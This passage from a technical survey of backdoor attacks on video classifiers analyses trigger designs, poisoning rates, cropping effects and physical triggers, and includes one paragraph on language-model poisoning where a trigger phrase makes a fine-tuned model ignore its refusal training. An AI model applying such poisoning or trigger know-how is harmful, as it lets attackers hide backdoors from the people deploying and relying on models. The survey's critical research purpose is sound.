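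If this is right, the attack depends heavily on the trigger's resemblance to the class, as an adversarial example would. The disturbance could also be responsible. It covered the whole frame in every clip of the class, so the model may have learned to recognise it instead of the small patch. The backdoor would then not activate at test time, because the attacker does not add the disturbance to test clips. Repeating the test with the trigger alone would separate the two explanations, but Zhao and colleagues don't report doing so.

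The fall to nearly 0% shows that the trigger cannot fool every I3D model regardless of its training. It is still unknown how much of the 82.2% comes from a learned backdoor and how much from the trigger acting as an adversarial example. The split matters to a victim because removing the poisoned clips would undo only the learned part.

### Poisoning the hardest clips

Guo and colleagues did not optimise their trigger against any model, which makes their results easier to interpret. Their attacker wants the classifier to accept a recording of a face as live, and so adds the trigger only to genuine live videos.

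The trigger is a wave like the one Bhalerao and colleagues used, but it changes only the blue values, because the human eye is least sensitive to blue light. In the main tests, one cycle lasted two frames, so the blue values stayed normal in one frame and dropped in the next. The drop was 14% in the training clips, which Guo and colleagues judged invisible. In testing, they used drops of up to 60%. The flicker would then be much more noticeable, but nobody would be watching for it if the face-checking system ran without staff.

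In the two-feature model, a stronger trigger signal at test time can make up for a small trigger weight. With a trigger weight of 2 and a content score of −4, the total is −2 and the probability of the target class is only 0.12. If the signal is 4.3 times as strong as in training, as in the most extreme of these tests, the trigger adds 8.6 and the probability rises to 0.99.

To find hard clips, the attacker trains a substitute model on the same data and ranks the live videos by the probability it assigns to "live". The attacker then adds the trigger to the lowest-ranked videos. In another version, the attacker also perturbs the content of these videos, as Turner and colleagues did. The substitute doesn't have to match the victim's model. In the main experiment, the substitute used AlexNet with an LSTM, while the victim's model used ResNet-18 with an LSTM.

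The training data came from Replay-Attack and included 410 live videos. The table gives the percentage of triggered recordings that the classifier labeled live, first with the test signal as weak as in training and then at its strongest.

| Share of live videos poisoned | Random videos | Hardest videos | Hardest videos, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 / 5.4 | 2.2 / 5.2 | 2.5 / 5.7 |
| 20% | 2.2 / 5.0 | 16.6 / 48.2 | 5.6 / 25.3 |
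| 30% | 2.2 / 4.9 | 52.4 / 79.2 | 63.4 / 99.4 |
| 40% | 1.9 / 6.8 | 74.8 / 97.6 | 80.2 / 98.8 |
| 50% | 6.7 / 27.2 | 92.8 / 100 | 89.7 / 99.1 |

At a poisoning rate of 30%, or 123 videos, the same trigger succeeded less than 5% of the time when the poisoned videos were chosen at random and up to 79% when they were the hardest ones. The disturbance raised success by 11 to 20 percentage points at that rate, but cut it by about half or more at 20%.

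Guo and colleagues don't report how the trigger affects an unpoisoned model, but the column for random videos is a fair substitute. A model trained on 41 triggered videos still let through at most 5.4% of triggered recordings, so the flicker alone evidently has little effect on this network. The poisoned models also didn't accept recordings in general. With the hardest 40% of the live videos poisoned, clean accuracy was 96.2%, compared with about 99% for the clean model. Even if every error were a recording that passed as live, only about 5% of the recordings would have passed. Most of the attack's success at that poisoning rate must therefore come from a learned backdoor.

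This result is better evidence for clean-label poisoning than the 82.2% on UCF-101, but the task was easier. There were only two classes, and the attacker poisoned 30% of the live videos, which is almost 8% of the training set, compared with the 0.3% that Zhao and colleagues altered on UCF-101. When the attacker poisoned only 10% of the live videos, no version of the attack worked.

The attack also succeeded against I3D, although the attacker still chose the videos with the AlexNet substitute. At 30%, with the weak test signal, the attack succeeded 92.1% of the time using the hardest videos and 14.4% using random ones. With the strongest signal, random videos reached 91.6%. Guo and colleagues suggest that networks with three-dimensional filters are easier to backdoor than those with an LSTM. They may be right, but a strong flicker could also mislead I3D without any poisoning. In *Over the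 Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony (2021) attacked a clean I3D with an optimised flicker that shifts each frame by a constant amount. Guo and colleagues did not optimise their wave, so it should be weaker, but without a test on a clean I3D, it is unclear how much of the 91.6% is due to the flicker alone.

The attack was less effective on MSU-MFSD, a smaller dataset with 165 live training videos. Poisoning the hardest 30% gave success rates from 40.5% to 87.5%, depending on the test signal. Choosing the videos at random gave 17.3% to 59.7%.

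An intruder would also have to pass the face recognition that follows the liveness check. Guo and colleagues ran triggered videos through a separate recognition network, which identified the right person every time.

### Poisoned clips without a trigger

Xie and colleagues kept the trigger out of the training data. Their attack links one source class to one target class, for example to make the model label tooth brushing as "ApplyEyeMakeup".

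The trigger is a small, faint patch of Perlin noise, a computer-generated texture that film and game studios use for natural-looking surfaces. An algorithm assigns random directions to the points of a grid and fills the space between them with smooth transitions. Xie and colleagues made time the third dimension of the grid, so the texture changes gradually from frame to frame. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) describes using Perlin noise against clean image models, so the noise too can cause errors without poisoning. *VICTOR* (2025) used the three-dimensional version in a method for auditing the copyright of video datasets.

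To make the poisoned clips, the attacker adds the trigger to clips of the source class and runs them through a pretrained network to get their features. The attacker then alters clips of the target class, by at most 8 out of 255 per pixel value, until a weighted average of their features matches those of the triggered clips. For one triggered clip v′ and poisoned clips v_i, the search minimises

‖ Σ w_i·F(v_i) − F(v′) ‖²

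where F(v) is the list of features for clip v, and the weights w_i are positive and add up to one. The poisoned clips still look like ordinary make-up videos and contain no patch.

The method works because a linear classifier's score for a weighted average of clips' features is the same weighted average of the clips' scores. If the classifier scores make-up above tooth brushing by 2 points for one poisoned clip and 4 for another, it scores make-up 3 points higher for a triggered clip whose features lie halfway between them. Once the classifier has learned to label the poisoned clips correctly, it must therefore also label the triggered clip as make-up. This works only if the victim's network computes the same features as the attacker's, so Xie and colleagues assume that the victim freezes most of the network.

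With 20% of the target class poisoned, or about 0.2% of the training set, the attack succeeded on 86% to 96% of clips with C3D and 87% to 93% with I3D, across nine pairs of UCF-101 classes. When the attacker and the victim used different networks, the success rate was at most about 50%.

Xie and colleagues also report higher success rates than Zhao and colleagues' attack for ten source classes, but the comparison is unreliable. Nine of the ten figures they list for the older attack are identical to the ones Zhao and colleagues published for the same actions as target classes, not source classes. The older trigger also had to work on clips from every other class, while Xie and colleagues' trigger has to work on clips from only one source class.

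The faint Perlin texture is harder to notice than Zhao and colleagues' older patch. Xie and colleagues showed students pairs of videos and asked whether they could see a difference. The students saw one in 157 of 246 pairs with Zhao and colleagues' patch, but in only 6 of 244 pairs with the Perlin texture, which is no more often than they reported a difference between identical videos (8 of 246). A poisoned clip with a correct label can therefore still look abnormal, although a reviewer usually wouldn't have the original for comparison.

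The model may not be responding to the trigger at all. A patch of 10 × 10 pixels, about 0.1% of the frame, had a success rate of 82.3%, almost as high as the 83.0% for a patch of 30 × 30. Such a small and faint patch probably changes a clip's features very little. Poisoned clips that match the features of triggered tooth brushing would then also match those of ordinary tooth brushing, and the model might confuse tooth brushing with the class of the poisoned clips even without the trigger.

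The accuracy figures don't rule out that the poisoned model assigns source-class clips to the target class even without the trigger. Misclassifying every clip of an average class would lower I3D's accuracy on UCF-101 by about 0.9 percentage points, and the reported loss is 1.2. On HMDB-51, it would lower accuracy by 1.2 points, and the reported loss is 1.3. Xie and colleagues report accuracy only for the whole test set. To show that they had planted a backdoor, they would also need to count how many untriggered source-class clips the model assigns to the target class.

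## How much poison is needed and what video processing does to the trigger

The poisoning rates in the video papers don't all use the same denominator. Zhao et al. counted poisoned clips as a share of the target class, so 30% meant 30 clips. Hammoud et al. and Li et al. counted them as a share of the whole training set, so 10% and 20% of UCF-101 mean roughly 950 and 1,900 clips.

### Poisoning rates on one scale

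The table converts the main results to a share of the whole training set. The first four rows are for I3D on UCF-101, which has 9,537 training clips. The last row is for Guo and colleagues' attack on a face anti-spoofing system.

| Attack | Rate as reported | Poisoned clips | Share of training set | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, relabelled | 10% of the whole set | about 950 | 10% | 99.6 |
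| Frequency trigger, relabelled | 20% of the whole set | about 1,900 | 17–20% | 97.3 |
| Universal adversarial trigger, clean-label | 30% of the target class | 30 | 0.3% | 82.2 |
| Perlin noise, clean-label, one source class | 20% of the target class | about 20 | 0.2% | 87–93 |
| Blue flicker, clean-label, hardest videos | 30% of the live videos | 123 | almost 8% | 52–79 |

With the frequency trigger, poisoned clips make up 17% of the training set if they are added to the clean set and 20% if they replace their originals. Zhao and colleagues poison 30% of one class. On HMDB-51, which has half as many classes as UCF-101, that is 0.6% of the training set.

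The table doesn't show that clean-label attacks need less poison. The main relabelling experiments used hundreds of clips and didn't test for the smallest number that works, and Zhao and colleagues' trigger may work partly because of weaknesses in the clean model. The size of the target class also limits how much a clean-label attack can poison. All 101 clips of "ApplyEyeMakeup" make up only 1.1% of the training set.

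A poisoning rate can refer to the target class or to the whole training set, which can make a result hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues write that their attack still succeeds more than 40% of the time when less than 1% of the data is poisoned. If "the data" means the target class, at most one clip is poisoned, and nearly all of the 40% would have to come from the trigger's effect on a clean model. If it means the whole training set, as many as 95 clips could be poisoned, and the claim adds little to the 82.2% success rate they reached with 30.

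Bhalerao and colleagues used a third unit, the 12-frame sequence. The 3% that was enough for their relabelling attack is at most about 430 of their 14,385 training sequences. Their 1,300 videos yielded about 33,300 sequences across training, validation and testing, or about 26 per video. An attacker who poisons whole videos could therefore get 430 sequences from only about 17 videos.

### How success rises with the poisoning rate

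Li and colleagues tested their frequency trigger on UCF-101 with four networks, at six poisoning rates between 1% and 40% of the whole training set. The attack success rate rose with the poisoning rate for all four networks. With 1% poisoned, or about 95 clips, it was around 80% for R(2+1)D, while the other three networks hardly learned the trigger. With 5%, or about 480 clips, it was above 90% for SlowFast and R(2+1)D.

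These figures are less precise than they look. In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 5% and varied how many frequency components they altered. One setting matches the 5% point on the first curve, but they report a success rate of around 80% for the same two networks, which differs from the first result by at least ten points. The difference may come from a different random choice of components or from ordinary variation between training runs.

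They chose 5% for that experiment because the number of altered components made little difference at 20%. A large amount of poison can apparently make up for a weak trigger. At 5%, S3D learned the backdoor only when they altered 7,225 components at each time index, while 625 were enough for SlowFast and R(2+1)D.

*SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers for still-image classifiers, found a similar trade-off: the poisoning rate made a large difference for small triggers and almost none for large ones. It also found that clean accuracy fell further as the rate rose, and that backdoors were easier to plant in models trained from scratch. Most of the video experiments start from pretrained models, so they may understate the risk to a model trained from scratch.

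A poisoning rate of about 5% also appears in work on newer kinds of model. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) retested image triggers that had performed poorly at 1% on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, and found that all of them worked reliably at about 5%. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacked a model that predicts future video for a self-driving car. It compared poisoned models with an unpoisoned one and found the attack much stronger at 5% than at 2.5%. In *BadVideo* (2025), an attack on models that generate video from text, every version succeeded more than 80% of the time at a poisoning rate of 20%. These studies differ too much in their tasks and measures of success to establish a common threshold.

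### Share or number?

All these experiments use a fixed dataset, so the share and the number of poisoned examples change together, and the results can't show which of them matters.

Poisoning 5% of UCF-101 takes about 480 clips. Poisoning 5% of a dataset of 240,000 clips would take 12,000, which few outside contributors could supply. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned clips rather than their share, 480 might still be enough, although they would make up only 0.2% of the larger dataset.

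In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 poisoned documents, it worked at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack failed with 100 documents.

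Their fine-tuning experiments more closely resemble action recognition, where researchers usually start from a pretrained model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

The two-feature model suggests why. A clean clip doesn't push the trigger weight, so adding clean clips lowers the poisoned share without changing the total push on that weight in one pass through the data. Real networks, however, use the same filters for the trigger and the action, so training on more clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw this happen slowly when they continued training on clean text alone.

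Evidence from images is mixed on whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) studied models that learn to match pictures with captions. An attack with 300 poisoned examples worked equally well whether the dataset had 50,000 examples or three million. An attack with 75 held up until the dataset reached a million examples and weakened at two and three million, so clean data can dilute a very small amount of poison. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) kept the poisoned share at 1% while enlarging the dataset, which increased the number of poisoned examples. The attacks showed no consistent trend, although they should have become stronger if the number alone determined success.

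Nobody appears to have run such a test on a video classifier, which would require holding the poisoned clips fixed while adding clean ones. The nearest comparison is between UCF-101 and HMDB-51 in Li and colleagues' main experiment, where the poisoned share was 20% on both datasets but HMDB-51 had only about half as many poisoned clips. Attack success was lower on HMDB-51 for I3D and S3D, as expected if the number of poisoned clips determines success, but almost the same for SlowFast and R(2+1)D. The datasets also contain different actions and footage, so this comparison cannot settle the question.

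### How sampling and cropping can remove a trigger

A model can learn the trigger from a poisoned clip only if the trigger remains after the victim processes the video. The trigger must also remain after processing at test time to activate the backdoor.

Sampling can skip the altered frames. Zhao and colleagues' CNN+LSTM model, for example, used one frame in five. If sampling started at a random point, a trigger in a single frame would have a 20% chance of reaching the model. If the trigger were in five consecutive frames, the sample would always include exactly one of them.

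Sampling can also change a rhythmic trigger. If a victim kept every second frame of a clip with Guo and colleagues' two-frame blue flicker, the flicker would disappear, leaving the clip either entirely normal or slightly less blue throughout. Bhalerao and colleagues' model received 12 frames per second, so it could register waves of at most six oscillations per second.

Cropping is especially likely to remove a patch in the corner. Suppose an attacker resizes a UCF-101 video to 256 × 341 pixels and puts a 20 × 20 pixel patch in the bottom right corner. The training software then cuts out a 224 × 224 square, which can start at any of 118 horizontal and 33 vertical positions. Only one of these 3,894 combinations includes the whole patch, and about 10% include any part of it. A centre crop, as in Carreira and Zisserman's test procedure, always misses the patch.

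Averaging predictions from several parts of a video at test time can weaken a trigger that remains in only some of those parts. Suppose the software cuts three squares from a clip of archery and only one contains the patch. If the model gives the target class a probability of 0.98 on that square and almost zero on the other two, the average is about 0.33. Archery might still average 0.6, in which case the clip would be labeled correctly.

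The success rates above 95% for relabelling mostly avoid these problems, because the researchers added the triggers after sampling.

### How many frames have to carry the trigger?

Hammoud and colleagues repeated their relabelling attack with the trigger in only some of the 32 frames, using the same number of triggered frames in training and testing. The table gives the attack success rates in percent for the static triggers on I3D, first on UCF-101 and then on Kinetics-Sounds.

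| Trigger | 1 frame | 8 frames | 16 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.6 / 83.0 | 99.6 / 98.6 | 99.7 / 99.2 | 99.6 / 99.1 |
| Blending | 65.2 / 49.1 | 96.3 / 92.0 | 98.6 / 96.6 | 99.3 / 97.5 |
| Stripes | 95.3 / 88.9 | 99.6 / 96.4 | 100 / 98.7 | 100 / 99.9 |
| Warping | 69.8 / 17.8 | 94.9 / 90.2 | 98.4 / 92.4 | 99.8 / 99.1 |
| Frequency change | 3.5 / 5.3 | 3.8 / 5.8 | 95.0 / 6.0 | 99.3 / 97.9 |

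The conspicuous triggers, the patch and the stripes, reached success rates between 83% and 95% when they appeared in a single frame. The faint frequency change failed on UCF-101 with eight frames but worked with 16, and on Kinetics-Sounds it failed even with 16. Varying the change from frame to frame helped on both datasets. The success rate was then 96.3% with eight frames on UCF-101, while on Kinetics-Sounds it was only 5.8% with eight frames and 60.5% with 16.

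When the model can't detect the trigger, a relabelled clip is just a clip with a wrong label. Wrong labels alone may explain success rates of 3% to 6%, because the model was trained on hundreds of ordinary-looking clips with the target label. They may also have lowered clean accuracy. On UCF-101, the models trained with one triggered frame scored 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points below the clean model, but on Kinetics-Sounds all five scored slightly above it.

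In a separate experiment on UCF-101, Hammoud and colleagues trained models with 1, 8, 16, 32 or a random number of triggered frames and tested each with 1, 8, 16 and 32. The model trained with a single triggered frame generally did best. They concluded that success depends mainly on how many frames carry the trigger at test time.

The two-feature model can explain this if the network averages its evidence for the trigger over all frames, so that k triggered frames give τ = k/32. A model trained with the trigger in every frame can stop learning when the trigger weight u is 8. One triggered frame in testing then adds 8/32 = 0.25 to the score, far too little to outweigh a content score of −4. A model trained with one triggered frame needs u = 256 to add the same 8 points, and more triggered frames in testing raise the score further.

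But the push on u is also 32 times weaker when only one frame carries the trigger, so the model may never learn a faint trigger. Training with one frame therefore probably has no advantage for the frequency change, which succeeded on 3.5% of clips when one frame carried it in both training and testing.

### Cropped, shortened and distorted clips

Zhao and colleagues tested their clean-label attack on I3D with data augmentation, which randomly alters training clips. They describe it as sampling, cropping or rotating frames. The attack succeeded 56.3% of the time on UCF-101, compared with 82.2% in the main experiment. Video classifiers are normally trained with random cropping and sampling, so the lower figure is probably closer to what an attacker could expect.

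Zhao and colleagues argue that a higher poisoning rate would easily overcome augmentation, but they don't report testing this. It may not hold, since success fell sharply once they had poisoned more than 70% of the target class. They also don't report how a model trained with augmentation but without poisoning responded to the trigger, so part of the 56.3% may be an effect the trigger would have on a clean model too.

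Li and colleagues acknowledged that a real attacker may not know how the victim samples frames. They added their frequency trigger to 32-frame clips from UCF-101 and then reduced the clips to 16 frames. With S3D, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of the shortened clips, compared with 96.9% of the full-length clips. Clean accuracy was 91.0%.

This is good evidence that the trigger still works when half its frames are dropped, but the test was mild. An average UCF-101 video lasts about seven seconds, or roughly 180 frames at 25 frames per second. An attacker who submits a whole video has to spread the trigger over all of them without knowing which 16 or 32 the victim will use. The frequency trigger may also have kept working because much of it is probably in the first and last few frames of the 32-frame clip. Keeping every second frame would retain some of those, but a short excerpt from the middle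 of a longer video might contain very little of the trigger.

A trigger that covers whole frames is much less sensitive to geometric changes. Bhalerao and colleagues' wave of brightness survived rotation, scaling and skewing because it multiplies every pixel in a frame by the same factor, which doesn't change when the pixels move. By contrast, rotating a 224 × 224 frame by 15 degrees about its centre would push a 20 × 20 corner patch completely outside the frame.

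Contrast changes do affect the wave, but they don't erase it. Gamma correction, a standard adjustment of screens and cameras, raises each pixel value x to a power γ. If the trigger has multiplied the pixel by a factor f, the result is

(f·x)^γ = f^γ · x^γ

so the whole frame is still multiplied by a single factor, now f^γ. For example, a factor of 0.8 becomes 0.64 if γ is 2 and about 0.89 if γ is 0.5. The wave keeps its rhythm and becomes deeper or shallower. This fits the small loss of success that Bhalerao and colleagues found over a wide range of gamma values. They attribute the slight gain in success from white balancing to the correction stretching the wave along with the contrast of the picture.

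### Models with a second input

Some video classifiers take a second input alongside the colour frames. This input may contain no trigger, or only a distorted version of it, and how that affects the attack depends on how the model combines the two inputs.

#### Optical flow

Two-stream classifiers receive colour frames and optical flow, a map of motion that gives each pixel's horizontal and vertical displacement. Separate networks process the two inputs, and the classifier combines their predictions.

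Zhao and colleagues added their universal adversarial trigger to the colour frames of UCF-101 clips and then computed the optical flow from the altered frames. With 70% of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate was 68.5% for the colour network, 15.2% for the flow network and 54.7% when the two networks' predictions were averaged. The 68.5% is not directly comparable with the 82.2% in their main experiment, where they poisoned 30% of the class.

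The trigger reached the flow network only as apparent movement, which the flow calculation derived from the trigger's pixel values. Zhao and colleagues had computed those values to mislead a network that takes colour frames as input. A pattern that resembles eye make-up to that network does not necessarily produce the movements of someone applying it. A patch that stayed the same in every frame would probably have even less effect on the flow network, because the flow there would be close to zero, as it is for a still background.

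The combined rate is higher than 41.9%, the midpoint between the two separate rates, because averaging the networks' predictions lets a confident prediction outweigh an unsure one. If the colour network gives the target class a probability of 0.95 and the flow network gives the correct class only 0.6, the target class can still have the higher average. The attack fails mainly on clips where the flow network is confident or the colour network is not.

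#### Sound

Hammoud and colleagues tested two soundtrack triggers on Kinetics-Sounds, a quiet tone at 800 hertz and quiet noise between 5,000 and 6,000 hertz. They classified the sound with ResNet-18, an image network, applied to spectrograms, which are images of a sound's energy at each frequency over time.

After relabelling, the tone succeeded on 96.4% of clips and the noise on 96.0%. Clean accuracy fell from 49.2% to 47.2% with the tone and 47.6% with the noise. Both triggers are well within the range of human hearing, though Hammoud and colleagues describe them as inaudible. They show that the triggers leave no clear mark on the spectrograms but do not report a listening test.

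They then combined sound and video models in two ways. In early fusion, a classifier learns from the joined features of both models. In late fusion, each model makes its own prediction and the system adds their class scores. The table gives attack success rates in percent across eight video triggers and the two sound triggers.

| Input with the trigger | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|
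| Video only | 98.2–99.8 | 63.4–75.1 |
| Sound only | 92.2–93.7 | 71.0–77.9 |
| Both | 99.8–100 | 99.3–100 |

Poisoning only one input, such as the video, was enough for a very successful attack with early fusion but was much less reliable with late fusion. This is probably because of what each part of the system learns from the false labels. Suppose the attacker adds a patch to clips of people washing dishes, leaves the sound unchanged and labels the clips as the target class. An early-fusion classifier trained on these clips can learn to ignore the sound of dishes whenever the video features indicate the patch.

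In late fusion, a sound model trained on clean data, without those false labels, still gives washing dishes a high score. Suppose the poisoned video model gives the target class 8 points and washing dishes 2. If the sound model adds 5 points to washing dishes and none to the target class, the target class wins by 8 to 7. If it adds 7 points, washing dishes wins by 9 to 8. Late fusion can give some protection, but only on clips where the sound model is confident enough to outweigh the poisoned score.

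The clean sound model in this experiment classified only 49.2% of clips correctly, and adding it to the clean video model by late fusion lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 80.3%. A more accurate sound model would probably have blocked more of the video attacks. But accuracy is not the only factor, because the poisoned sound model outweighed the much more accurate clean video model on 71% to 78% of clips. Late fusion adds up scores without accounting for how reliable each model is, so a trigger that produces a very high score in the weaker model can still determine the result.

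## Real cameras and newer video models

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers added the trigger to the test clip in software, so the model received exactly the pixel values they had chosen. This is realistic for an attacker who supplies a video file, for example by uploading it to a site that sorts videos automatically. But an intruder in front of a security camera controls only the scene, so the trigger has to pass through the lens, the sensor and compression before it reaches the model.

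### What a camera does to a trigger

Some triggers would survive filming better than others. A printed square would still be visible, but it would move and tilt, change colour with the light, and appear half as wide if the person carrying it stood twice as far away. Li and colleagues' frequency trigger probably wouldn't survive. It changes a typical pixel by about two levels out of 255, which sensor noise alone can do, and its pattern has to line up with the frame. Frame lag and compression glitches, two of the natural-looking faults that Hammoud and colleagues used, arise in the camera or on the network, so a person who only stands in front of the lens can't produce them. A wave of brightness doesn't need an exact position, but Bhalerao and colleagues tested theirs only with simulated filming.

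In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found that fixed-trigger attacks on still-image classifiers became far less effective when the trigger's position or appearance in testing differed from that in training. In the two-feature model, with a trigger weight of 8 and a content score of −4, a perfect copy of the trigger gives the target class a probability of 0.98. If distance and poor light reduce the trigger signal from 1 to 0.4, the total score falls from 4 to −0.8 and the probability to 0.31.

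The mismatch is smaller if the training data contain the trigger as a real object. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) attacked face-recognition models with everyday objects that people wore or held in the training photographs. An attacker could later activate the backdoor by wearing the same object, without access to the camera's software. The researchers concluded that such attacks are a realistic threat.

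*Physical Backdoor* (Yin et al., 2024) compared digital and physical tests of an attack that used temperature as the trigger. The target was an object detector, a model that locates and names objects in a picture. The attack succeeded up to 98.38% of the time with a thermal camera at a traffic intersection and in a car park, and up to 98.21% of the time in the digital tests. A real camera therefore doesn't have to weaken a backdoor. This may not hold for action recognition with normal cameras, because a thermal camera records heat and so is much less affected by ordinary lighting, and the detector did not have to recognise actions.

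### A body movement as the trigger

*Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks Against Skeleton Action Recognition* (Zheng et al., 2024) reports the main physical test for action recognition. Its target classifiers receive the positions of a person's joints in each frame instead of the picture. The trigger is an uncommon, inconspicuous body movement that an attacker can perform in front of the camera while doing something else.

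Zheng and colleagues made the poisoned examples by merging this movement into existing skeleton sequences. They tested the attack both by giving sequences from other classes the target class's label and by keeping the labels correct. For the clean-label version, they added a method of strengthening the trigger, which fits the earlier finding that a model is less likely to learn a trigger when the labels are correct. They report that the attack worked across several datasets, networks and poisoning rates.

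The researchers then imitated a physical attack by recording people with a Kinect V2, a Microsoft camera that measures depth as well as colour. The backdoor also worked on these recordings. This result is better evidence about real use than any result from edited clips, because people vary the speed, size and angle of a movement, and the sensor makes errors in locating their joints.

The skeleton format removes much of what makes a physical attack on ordinary video difficult. *NTU RGB+D 60&120 skeleton with coordinates dataset* (Wang, 2024) describes a large collection of actions recorded with the same type of camera. Its skeleton data give three coordinates for each of 25 joints, or 75 numbers per person per frame, while a colour frame from the same recording has 1920 × 1080 pixels, or about 6.2 million numbers. The skeleton leaves out clothing, lighting, the background and any object in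 the person's hand. A model that receives colour video has to separate the movement from all of these itself, but with skeleton data the software that finds the joints has already done so.

The skeleton experiment can't show how well a printed patch, a flicker or a faint texture would work when filmed, since none of these reaches the classifier directly. A movement might still work as a trigger for I3D or SlowFast, because networks trained on Kinetics have useful features for human motion. But these networks can also recognise many actions from the scene or from objects, so they might learn to ignore a small gesture. This research includes no test of a poisoned action classifier on ordinary colour video of people performing a trigger.

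An unpoisoned baseline would also matter when the trigger is a movement. If the target class were "ApplyEyeMakeup", even a clean model could predict it when a hand moves briefly towards the face.

### Transformers for action recognition

Most of the networks in the backdoor experiments date from 2017 and 2018. Many newer action classifiers are transformers, which compare patches of the frames. Among the action-recognition studies discussed here, only Li and colleagues tested a transformer for ordinary video, a single model called TimeSformer, in their paper's appendix.

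With 20% of the UCF-101 training set poisoned, the Fourier and cosine versions of the trigger both succeeded on more than 97% of clips against a TimeSformer. The model's clean accuracy was 93.2% with the Fourier trigger and 92.2% with the cosine trigger. Both figures are higher than those of the paper's four convolutional networks on the same dataset, so the backdoor does not depend on a weak classifier. The paper reports no accuracy for a TimeSformer trained on clean data, so how much the attack lowers clean accuracy is unknown.

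The test was also narrower than the one on convolutional networks. To save computation, Li and colleagues used only UCF-101 and two versions of their own trigger, with clips of eight frames instead of 32. An eight-frame clip has eight time components, but the attack is supposed to alter ten neighbouring ones. If the component numbering wrapped around, the Fourier version changed all eight by about the same amount. The added waves would largely cancel out in every frame except the first, and TimeSformer could have learned the trigger from that frame alone. The result shows that a video transformer can learn a faint trigger, but it is weak evidence that such a model can learn a change over time.

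Small trigger patches may work less reliably on transformers. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) tested three transformers on image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, using driving scenes. All three were broadly as vulnerable as conventional networks, but ViT-B and DeiT, the two that compare regions across the whole image, had more trouble learning the backdoor reliably. The researchers suggest that a small local trigger can get lost in these comparisons.

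TimeSformer divides frames in a similar way. A 20 × 20 pixel square in the corner of a 224 × 224 frame touches only four of the frame's 196 patches. The square appears in every frame, which may make up for its small size. Hammoud and colleagues tested their triggers on I3D, SlowFast and TSM, so it is unclear whether a plain patch would also reach 99% on a transformer.

Most of the studies from 2025 and 2026 concern models that do something other than classify actions, so the studies' implications for action recognition have to be inferred. The inference is stronger for some studies than for others.

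### Video segmentation

*Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* provides the most direct evidence that image triggers may not work on every video model. The tests mainly used SAM2, which traces an object that the user marks with a point, a box or a complete outline. The researchers poisoned 5% of the training data by pairing triggered frames with an empty outline, so that the model would learn to miss the marked object. They then measured the share of triggered test frames for which the model returned nothing.

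Under ordinary poisoning, image triggers based on blending, warping and a frequency change failed, as the plain patch did. They succeeded on at most 4% of frames. Even an unpoisoned model returned an empty outline on 2.1% of frames when the user marked the object with a point, so the poisoning had almost no effect.

The researchers then changed the training procedure. In the first stage, they trained the part of the model that turns a frame into features, called the encoder, with the loss

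‖f(x) − f′(x_target)‖²

where f(x) is the list of features for a triggered frame x, and f′(x_target) is the list that a clean encoder computes for an image of the attacker's choice. Lowering this loss gives all triggered frames nearly the same features. A second loss keeps the features of clean frames where they were. In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the part that draws the outline to return nothing when it receives the triggered features.

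The table gives the results for the patch on DAVIS, a dataset of 150 short videos. Each cell shows the attack success rate in percent, then the quality of the outlines on clean video, from 0 to 1.

| Training | Point | Box | Complete outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 2.1 / 0.53 | 0.0 / 0.73 | 0.0 / 0.74 |
| Ordinary poisoning | 3.5 / 0.37 | 0.0 / 0.58 | 0.0 / 0.64 |
| Two-stage attack | 93.0 / 0.38 | 92.2 / 0.59 | 48.3 / 0.64 |

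The attack is weakest when the user supplies a complete outline, because the model then has the most information about where the object is. With point marks, the quality score on clean inputs fell from 0.53 for the clean model to 0.38 for the poisoned one, a drop that a victim with both models would probably notice. The researchers describe clean performance as largely preserved, which is true mainly in comparison with ordinary poisoning.

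To explain why ordinary poisoning failed, the researchers compared the gradients of clean and triggered versions of the same frame. The cosine similarity between two gradients is 1 if they would change the encoder in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. It averaged about 0.27 under ordinary poisoning and −0.21 under the two-stage attack. Ordinary training therefore adjusted the encoder in fairly similar ways for both versions and did not teach it separate features for the trigger. When the researchers skipped the first stage of the attack, the success rate with a point mark fell to 3.9%, which supports this explanation.

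An attacker must control the training to use the two-stage method, so the threat is a downloaded model with a hidden backdoor. An outsider who can only contribute video would be limited to the ordinary attack. That attack failed on SAM2, but the reported tests used only one poisoning rate, 5%, and five passes over the data, so they don't rule out data poisoning. The failure matters less for action classifiers, because ordinary relabelling has already succeeded on several of them in two laboratories.

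The segmentation tests also come closer to real scenes than most work on action recognition. The researchers edited a leaf, a traffic cone or a baseball into the lower left of each frame, and these objects worked as triggers 91% to 94% of the time. They also applied simulated camera effects to the patch. With a point mark, the success rate was 91.8% before these effects and hardly changed with brightness or colour. It fell to 76.4% when the patch was half its normal size, 73.8% when it was blurred by motion and 68.1% when three quarters of it was covered.

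Heavy JPEG compression raised the attack's success rate from 91.8% to 98.0% with a point mark, and from 42.7% to 76.1% with a complete outline. The compression may have damaged the picture so much that the model lost more objects, since it is unlikely to make a trigger clearer. The researchers give no results for a clean model under the same effects. All of these tests took place in software, so they show which changes in a scene are likely to matter but not how well the attack would work with a real camera.

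### Predicting the road ahead

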